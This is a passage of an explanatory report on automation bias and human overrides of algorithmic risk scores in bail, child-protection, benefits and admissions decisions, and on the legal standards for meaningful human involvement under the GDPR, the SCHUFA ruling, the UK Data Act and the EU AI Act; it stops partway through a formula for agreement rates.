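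Seeing a risk assessment changed how much weight participants gave to risk. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan task, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid granted by 8.3 percent. These effects are modest, but they can occur even when the score is correct, so a reviewer looking only for errors would miss the change in the policy's balance between safety and other goals.

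### Whether people defer to software in particular

The results so far don't show whether people defer to software more than they would to any other adviser. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch studies, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants decided which teacher should lose a job. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The 605 citizens in the first study followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and the result held in a second study of 904 citizens and a third of 1,345 civil servants.

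Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as no evidence of automation bias, which is right if the term means deferring to machines more than to people. But people could follow an algorithm and an expert equally and still follow both too much, so the comparison can't rule out automation bias as defined here. Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern when people rated faces. Seeing an earlier answer shifted their ratings, whatever its source. If the problem is deference to advice in general, replacing the software with a human expert would not remove it.

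The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Citizens were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and expert predictions. The civil servants did not show this selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but untested, because no comparable group of civil servants took part before the scandal.

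Police officers have shown a milder version of the pattern. In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not change their trust. This is reassuring if the software is wrong and the officer is right, but less so if the agency bought the software to correct officers' habits, because officers will tend to ignore recommendations that conflict with those habits.

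### Volunteers, cadets and professionals

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers with no training in the task, no caseload, and little to lose by being wrong. Research on people closer to the job has had mixed results.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets took part in 2025, and the public answered a nine-country survey in 2022. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The totals behind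 these rates include trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training on AI and military decisions may explain the gap. The gap may instead reflect the cadets' greater skill at recognizing aircraft. In practice rounds without time pressure, they got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. People who can't use the guide have little reason to prefer their own guesses to the AI's. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

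The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates aversion by a lot, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. In that case, a cadet who was right and kept his answer after learning that the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice. AI advice appeared in four-ninths of the rounds, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, which is close to the 516 in the analysis.

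In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied admissions officers making real decisions at a selective American university in 2022. Two models scored 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate, but they were trained on data from slightly different years and gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. The officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. Of those 14,305 applicants, they admitted about 4.4 percent when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

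The officers did not follow the score mechanically. Lee and colleagues rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but when only 4 percent of applicants get in, one point is a quarter of an applicant's chances, so the experiment could have missed an effect that applicants would care about. It also can't show whether officers caught errors, since an admission decision has no agreed right answer. The officers also had essays and reference letters, and they received the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. A clerk who sees "recommend stopping payment" and a short form has more reason to follow the recommendation.

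Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice in an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

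Studies of laboratory volunteers show reasonably well how advice misleads people, since trained professionals make the same kinds of error, but they are a poor guide to how often a given group of officials will make them. That rate can be higher or lower than the volunteers', depending on the officials' skill, the other information they have and how the agency presents the output. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), time pressure and complex tasks may increase deference, but in its own data child-welfare hotline workers departed more often from scores that were wrong.

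### What reduces deference

One remedy is to make people judge the case before they see the advice. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), in which volunteers judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when they saw it before forming their own judgment. Changing the order adds little work where an official has to read the file anyway.

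Requiring people to record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's advice may not slow them down. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays either with an AI's findings in view from the start or after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first had made them more attached to their own view. If an agency's tool is highly accurate, the harm from officials rejecting its good advice could outweigh the benefit of their rejecting its bad advice.

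In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs that force people to think about an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediately showing the answer and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A 30-second wait would add half an hour to the day of a clerk who handles 60 claims, and agencies that bought software to save time will be tempted to remove the delay.

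Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes in its summary of earlier research that they can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A clerk who is told that a claim was flagged for "unusual income pattern" has a reason to believe the flag but nothing to check. If she is told instead that the March payslip shows £400 more than the claim form, she can look at the payslip to see whether the flag is wrong.

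People can also learn from seeing a system fail. Bahner and colleagues exposed some participants to faulty diagnoses during training, and those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than others who had only been told that it could fail. But some still checked too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a workplace version, "reliance drills", which test whether staff have come to depend too heavily on an AI. An agency could add known errors to the queue and tell officials afterwards which ones they missed. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that too many planted errors might instead make officials averse to the system's advice.

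Nearly all of these measures apply when the system gives advice, so they are better at preventing errors of commission than errors of omission. Skitka's students missed problems even with accurate gauges in front of them. A clerk who receives only flagged claims never opens the others, so a prompt on a flagged claim will not help her find problems in claims the system did not flag.

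## When overriding the recommendation helps

An official who doubts automated advice can make matters worse by overriding it too freely. An override helps when her answer is better than the recommendation she rejects, but she often overrides advice without knowing at the time whether it is wrong. Overrides therefore help an agency if, as a group, they remove more errors than they add.

### The break-even point

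Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. Officials who follow every one make 200 errors. If they instead override 100 recommendations at random, they will correct about 20 errors but introduce about 80 new ones, raising the total to about 260.

In general, if officials override n recommendations and a share q of those were wrong, then

change in errors = n(1 − q) − nq = n(1 − 2q)

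The change is negative only when q is more than one half. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides therefore help only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. In the example, officials would have to pick out wrong recommendations more than two and a half times as often as they would by chance. With a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, they would have to do so more than ten times as often. An official with only a vague suspicion should usually look for more evidence before overriding a good tool.

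Unequal costs move the break-even point. Let A be the harm an override adds when the recommendation was right, and R the harm it removes when the recommendation was wrong. Overrides then reduce harm if

q > A / (A + R)

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate them all, and it recognizes that investigations burden families. Suppose people agree that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. A hotline worker who investigates against the tool's advice then does good on balance if more than 10 percent of those children are in danger. Closing cases that the tool recommends investigating does good only if more than 90 percent of those recommendations are wrong. She should therefore be much more willing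 to add an investigation than to drop one. Someone who thinks a missed child is only twice as bad as a needless investigation would put the two break-even points at 33 and 67 percent, so officials who agree on the facts can still disagree about when to override.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Applying this rule requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. If a judge releases a man against advice to detain him, she can later learn whether he missed court or was arrested again, but if she detains him against advice to release him, nobody learns what he would have done. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. Researchers can't infer the missing outcomes from released defendants with the same score, because judges released those people partly because they seemed safer.

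Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether people decide better than an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. They first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have offended. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent, depending on the assumption.

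### How 62 bail judges compared with their algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those who scored 6, about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which the study defines as missing court or being arrested again.

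Angelova and colleagues got round the missing outcomes as follows.

1. They held leniency fixed. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they compared her with the algorithm releasing the 85 percent with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from whom each would release and not from how many.
2. They estimated how often all defendants below a given score would commit misconduct if released. Judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined who got which judge, and the judges saw similar defendants. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of these defendants she released against the misconduct rate among them. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes are missing.
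3. They repeated this for other scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.
4. They subtracted the algorithm's rate from each judge's rate, corrected for chance variation, and estimated how many judges truly did better or worse.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent outperformed it. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The result changed little when the researchers counted only violent offenses or weighted offenses by their social cost. They report the same split in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, which, unlike the working paper, has been peer reviewed.

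The study also estimates that 69 percent of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, versus 6 for the main result.

The study's averages imply that about 29 percent of the high-risk defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct. By the break-even rule, releasing them was a mistake on balance only if misconduct is at least two and a half times as bad as a needless detention. Decisions to detain defendants against the algorithm's advice are harder to defend. Only about 14 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing would have committed misconduct. If the two errors are equally bad, detaining some of these defendants is justified only if more than half of those detained would have committed misconduct.

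### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not simply override the recommendation less often. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Experience, gender, race, political party and a past as a prosecutor did not predict performance.

Both groups of judges used the information in the algorithm in nearly the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were less willing to release people without a telephone number or with an out-of-state address, though neither strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors that predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required drug treatment or supervision. In a survey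 that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges' decisions. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change significantly.

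These findings are less certain than the overall split, because 10 percent of 62 judges is only about six people. Judges also had little chance to do well. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted under five minutes. They seldom asked the defendant a question, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The study is good evidence against overrides made in those conditions, but weaker evidence about a judge who has time to hear both sides.

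### Overriding and blame

Judges also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Court officers there phoned judges with the facts of each case and could mention whether a tool rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but the tool stayed the same. Judges could already hear the rating, so the new recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations work only by informing judges.

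Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from 31 percent beforehand. For marginal cases, just below the line between moderate and high risk, they rose by an estimated 6.2 points from a base of 16 percent.

The law also began requiring officers to mention the rating, which could explain part of this. To account for that, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. Judges' responses there suggested they had already used the rating in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone raised the share of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 percent.

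Her explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the judge, who can point out that she followed the official advice. In a simplified version of her model, a judge is lenient if

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct < chance that bail keeps him in jail × cost to her of jailing him

Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer 10 units of blame. Money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping him in jail, which would be a loss to her of 3 units. Her expected loss is 2 units from leniency and 1.5 from money bail, so she sets bail. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame, her expected loss from leniency falls to 1 unit, and she releases him even though his risk is the same.

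The data fit this account but don't prove it, since nobody measured blame. Judges may instead have respected the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words over the phone were enough.

Judges' behavior around elections is further evidence that blame affects their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A judge who releases someone against advice has no one to share the blame with, which matters most when she is about to face voters.

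### A randomized trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a result more favorable to judges. *Man and machine* (2026) calls it the first randomized field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges received the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the assignment was essentially random because a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. Defendants did not know whether the judge had the assessment.

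In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 of these cases. They counted as errors both releasing someone without cash bail who then misbehaves and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved anyway. Nobody can observe the second error, but randomization lets researchers compare the totals.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number G would behave if released without cash bail. Random assignment makes G about the same in both groups. Without the assessment, the judge releases 750 people without cash bail, and 600 behave while 150 do not. Her errors are 150 + (G − 600). With the assessment, she releases 750, and 620 behave while 130 do not, so her errors are 130 + (G − 620). Subtracting the second total from the first cancels G and leaves 40, the number of errors the assessment prevented.

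In the actual trial, the assessment raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations from about 70 to 75 percent but did not significantly change the error rate. Following the recommendations in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for violent offenses, so the judge's overrides helped by this measure. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

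This finding can be consistent with the mid-Atlantic study because the researchers tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, with the tool's own threshold. Among the cases decided without the assessment, the tool would have recommended cash bail in 36 percent, while the judge required it in 25 percent. Since most defendants don't misbehave, a harsher threshold leads to many needless bail decisions. The tool could therefore have made more errors than the judge even if it ranked defendants better.

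The Dane County judge also had more information. Every case included a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defense attorney sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The mid-Atlantic judges rarely learned anything useful from the hearing.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County created an unplanned test of whether officials override the right recommendations. The county began using its screening tool in August 2016. Some of the tool's database queries were later found to have wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores, though most of the errors were small. The tool also marked the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one.

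*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were well placed to notice errors because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. For example, a worker who saw a long history of earlier reports had reason to doubt a score calculated as if there were none.

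In this test, a "wrong" score means one that the model would not have produced with correct data. The workers noticed faulty inputs, but this doesn't show that they could tell when a correctly calculated score was a poor prediction for a particular child.

Workers also seem to have made the tool's effects more equal. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white children was smaller in the workers' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities. These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared the workers with the algorithm acting alone, while the earlier study compared workers' decisions before and after they had the tool. However, a smaller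 gap is not by itself evidence of more accurate decisions.

### Rationing overrides

Officials can't override without limit even where the rules allow it, because an override may use up a scarce place in a program or a supervisor's time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a given period. She should use one only if it does more good now than she could expect it to do later.

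For example, suppose an official has one override and two decisions left. An override would achieve nothing in half of all cases and do 10 units of good on average in the other half. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 units on average, so she should use it on the first case only if the gain is above 5. If most gains are similar, she has little reason to wait. If a few rare cases bring enormous gains, such as housing someone in immediate danger, she should save the override for one of them.

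Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there assigned households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing without any algorithm, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual choice and treated departures from it as overrides. When places in transitional housing had recently opened up, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the tree had predicted transitional housing. The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The researchers caution that staffing could explain this, or that the households waiting after a weekend may be in worse shape. If staffing is the reason, a household's chance of an override depends partly on the day it asks for help.

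The model assumes that caseworkers can tell how much each override would help, which most of the mid-Atlantic judges apparently could not. Even when caseworkers can't tell, a cap limits the harm from poor overrides. In the opening example, 10 random overrides would add about 6 errors instead of 60. But the same cap would also deprive an agency of most of the benefit from its best officials.

### The case for restricting overrides

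The argument for restricting overrides assumes that a decision has a measurable aim, so researchers can tell which overrides were right. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city comes close to meeting this condition because the law requires judges to consider only misconduct, though arrest data are an imperfect record of crime. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. In homeless services, the rule may give priority to the neediest household while evaluators measure how many households stay housed. A caseworker who passes over the neediest family for one that would benefit more breaks the rule but improves the outcome that evaluators measure.

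The argument also depends on overrides working against that aim on average. The evidence for this is strong in one city, and similar evidence comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who often overrode a job test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Evidence from Dane County and Allegheny County points the other way. A plausible reason is that officials there had useful information that the tool lacked or had misread. An agency would therefore have to measure the effects of its own officials' overrides before it could justify restricting them.

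Fairness can be a reason to restrict overrides even when accuracy is not. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research on another pretrial tool in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. But in the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and those who were more accurate than the algorithm generally did better on fairness too.

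A further premise, that an agency can't restrict only the officials who override badly, seems largely correct. The mid-Atlantic judges averaged about 600 cases each, but estimates of each judge's performance were still too imprecise to be reliable. However, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so some judges are more skilled, even if it is hard to tell which ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which information to use, or adding to the algorithm the information that the best judges use.

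Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that fewer total errors are enough to justify the restriction, but a good average can hide poor treatment of unusual cases. Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. In 20 of them, the file contains another person's criminal record, and the tool is wrong in 15 of those 20. An official who overrides only those 20 reduces the total from 50 errors to 40. If overrides are banned, accuracy stays at 95 percent, but 15 of those 20 people get the wrong decision.

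*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in data and unusual facts as reasons to let judges override an algorithm's recommendation. It also says that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, and that people may regard a decision about them as legitimate only if a person has considered their individual circumstances. This could justify keeping judges' discretion even if it leads to some extra errors. The argument is weaker when the judge has decided before the hearing and never speaks to the defendant, who is then subject to her errors without getting the individual attention that was supposed to justify her discretion.

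An agency could allow overrides only on grounds the tool can't take into account, such as a mistake in the record or a relevant fact it doesn't use. It would have to specify those grounds carefully, because the weaker mid-Atlantic judges also relied on facts outside the algorithm, such as a missing telephone number. Angelova and colleagues recommend regularly telling judges about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. But judges would then learn only about leniency that went wrong, which could make them harsher without making them more accurate. They would also need to know how many of the people they released against the tool's advice came back to court and stayed out of trouble.

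## What counts as meaningful human involvement

Many laws require an official to take part in a decision whether or not her overrides improve it. Meaningful human involvement is the legal standard for whether her part is real or only a formality. Some laws exempt an agency from restrictions on automated decisions if it meets this standard, while others prohibit it from using the tool unless it does. Both give agencies a reason to present a hurried signature as a decision, so how the law describes the official's part matters a great deal.

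### Five conditions

Statutes and regulators' guidance name much the same conditions, though seldom all of them together.

1. Authority: the official may depart from the output, and her departure takes effect.
2. Competence: she knows what the output means, and knows the subject well enough to disagree with it.
3. Information: she can see the evidence in the case as well as the output.
4. Time: she has long enough to look at that evidence.
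5. Consideration: she actually weighs the case before she decides.

An inspector can check the first four by looking at an agency's rules, training records, screens and workloads. Consideration is harder to verify because much of it happens in the official's head. An official can meet all five and still miss errors.

EU data protection regulators set out most of this list in guidelines from 2018. They wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. They called anything less a "token gesture", a phrase Green quotes. They did not mention time, but Ben Wagner and colleagues, cited by Zuiderveen Borgesius, warn that people often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to decide the individual case.

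People who rely on software can lose the skill of spotting its errors, so an official who met the standard in her first month may not meet it a year later, even under the same rules. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that agencies should test whether staff who have used a tool for a long time still notice its failures.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

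The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public agencies. It allows a state to fully automate benefit decisions if it passes a law that protects claimants, at least by letting them state their case, challenge the decision and have a person intervene.

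Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidance that Green quotes, Britain's data protection regulator says a decision still falls under the article even if a person has "rubber-stamped" it. Otherwise, any agency could avoid Article 22 by hiring a clerk to approve each decision with one click.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered another way of avoiding the rules on automated decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

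Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Software computed the score, so the court easily found that the processing was automated. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. For the effects, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score.

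The court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody complains.

The ruling's reasoning could apply to government. Suppose a national agency scores benefit claimants and a city clerk refuses nearly everyone with a high score. The score may then count as the decision, even though the clerk signs the refusals. But the ruling does not quantify "strongly", and it involved three separate parties. An agency that both computes and uses a score could argue that the gap does not arise, since the claimant can demand the information from the body that decides. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site,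 points out, the other elements were clearer than whether a score is a decision. The court settled that question by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so a different description could change the result.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a package of digital reforms. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has a position too (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The 2018 wording applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a common text.

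### Police data in the EU

Police and prosecutors are covered by a separate law, the EU directive on police data. Article 11 requires member states to ban decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. States may make exceptions by law, with safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a suspect can hardly refuse the police freely. Member states had to pass national laws implementing the directive by May 2018.

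Article 11 also depends on the word "solely". The CJEU was more specific about police review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). That case concerned a different directive, under which authorities screen air passenger records for links to terrorism and serious crime. The directive already required staff to check each match themselves. The court held that states must give those staff clear rules and objective criteria for the check, and that the staff must document it. These requirements don't rule out careless reviews, but they give an inspector a record to examine afterwards.

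### Britain's new definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The replacement, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect in February 2026. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

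The act also relaxed the rule that contains this standard. Agencies may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the person affected and let that person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. For most decisions, the presence of a real reviewer therefore now determines whether the person gets those safeguards, rather than whether the process is lawful. An agency with a nominal reviewer might wrongly deny them. Police have parallel rules. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful involvement.

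### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems and the people around them, rather than setting a test for whether a given decision had enough human involvement. These systems include many used by police, benefits offices, border agencies and courts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

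The article also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, because in Bahner's experiment people who had only been told that an aid could fail checked it less than those who had seen it fail. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include time, but Article 26 sets no minimum.

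For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. How much the second person adds depends on how similar the two reviewers' mistakes are. Suppose each misses 40 percent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 16 percent. But some strangers look so alike that they fool almost everyone. If half of the false matches are hard, with each reviewer missing 70 percent, and half are easy, with each missing 10 percent, then each still misses 40 percent on average, but both miss 25 percent. The second reviewer still catches over a third of the false matches that the first misses. Separate confirmation is important because she catches fewer if she knows her colleague's answer.

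The police may be exempt from this rule, because it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false identification can lead to detention.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the act, which covers policing and public benefits. For high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, the duties apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. By contrast, the act's ban on some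 crime predictions has applied since February 2025.

### Federal rules in the United States and Canada

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Kupor later applied the same phrase to hiring. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. It is in effect, but it binds only federal agencies, not the county courts and city police who use many of the tools described here. A later administration can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

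Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, also binds only federal bodies. It sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. Under the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions at the two highest levels need "specific human intervention points" and a human must make the final decision. The 2025 revision still requires a human to make the final decision at those levels. Unlike a uniform ban on "solely" automated decisions, the levels give agencies a reason to put human effort where errors do the most harm.

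### Four officials under the standard

Consider four officials in a benefits office where software scores each claim and recommends payment or refusal.

One reviewer has 30 seconds for each claim. That is enough to notice that two dates of birth differ, but if the file takes ten minutes to read, she can look at only a twentieth of it. The EU guidelines require her to consider all the relevant data, which she cannot do in that time, so her part is probably a formality in any case that depends on the file. None of the rules above sets a minimum time, so a claimant would have to find out the reviewer's workload and argue that it made review impossible.

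An official who is not allowed to depart from the score fails any version of the standard, because her signature cannot affect the outcome. Few agencies would put such a ban in writing. They are more likely to require a supervisor's approval for overrides, as Allegheny County does for the riskiest calls. Whether the official's involvement is meaningful then depends on whether supervisors approve overrides in practice.

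An agency has to apply the standard to each step that affects someone, including the steps that no official sees. The official on the fraud desk has an hour for each flagged claim, reads everything and often rejects the flag, so her own decisions easily meet the standard. But she sees only flagged claims, and the software alone decides the rest. If it pays every unflagged claim in full, few claimants have cause to complain. At a child-protection hotline, however, an unflagged call might mean that nobody visits the child, and software would then have made a significant decision with no human involvement. Similarly, if payment stops while a flagged claim waits for review, the claimant may miss his rent before any person has looked at the case.

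The last official reads every file carefully and agrees with the software 99 percent of the time. She meets all five conditions, but her record looks like that of someone who approves everything. The SCHUFA ruling weakens her position because the court inferred the score's influence from how often refusals followed it. Her best argument is that she would have reached the same results without the score, and so does not draw strongly on it. The agency would need evidence other than her decisions to prove that.

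### Why an agreement rate cannot settle it

An official's agreement rate depends on the tool as well as on her. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones she overrides, and f the share of right ones she overrides. Then

agreement rate = 1 − ec − (1 − e)f

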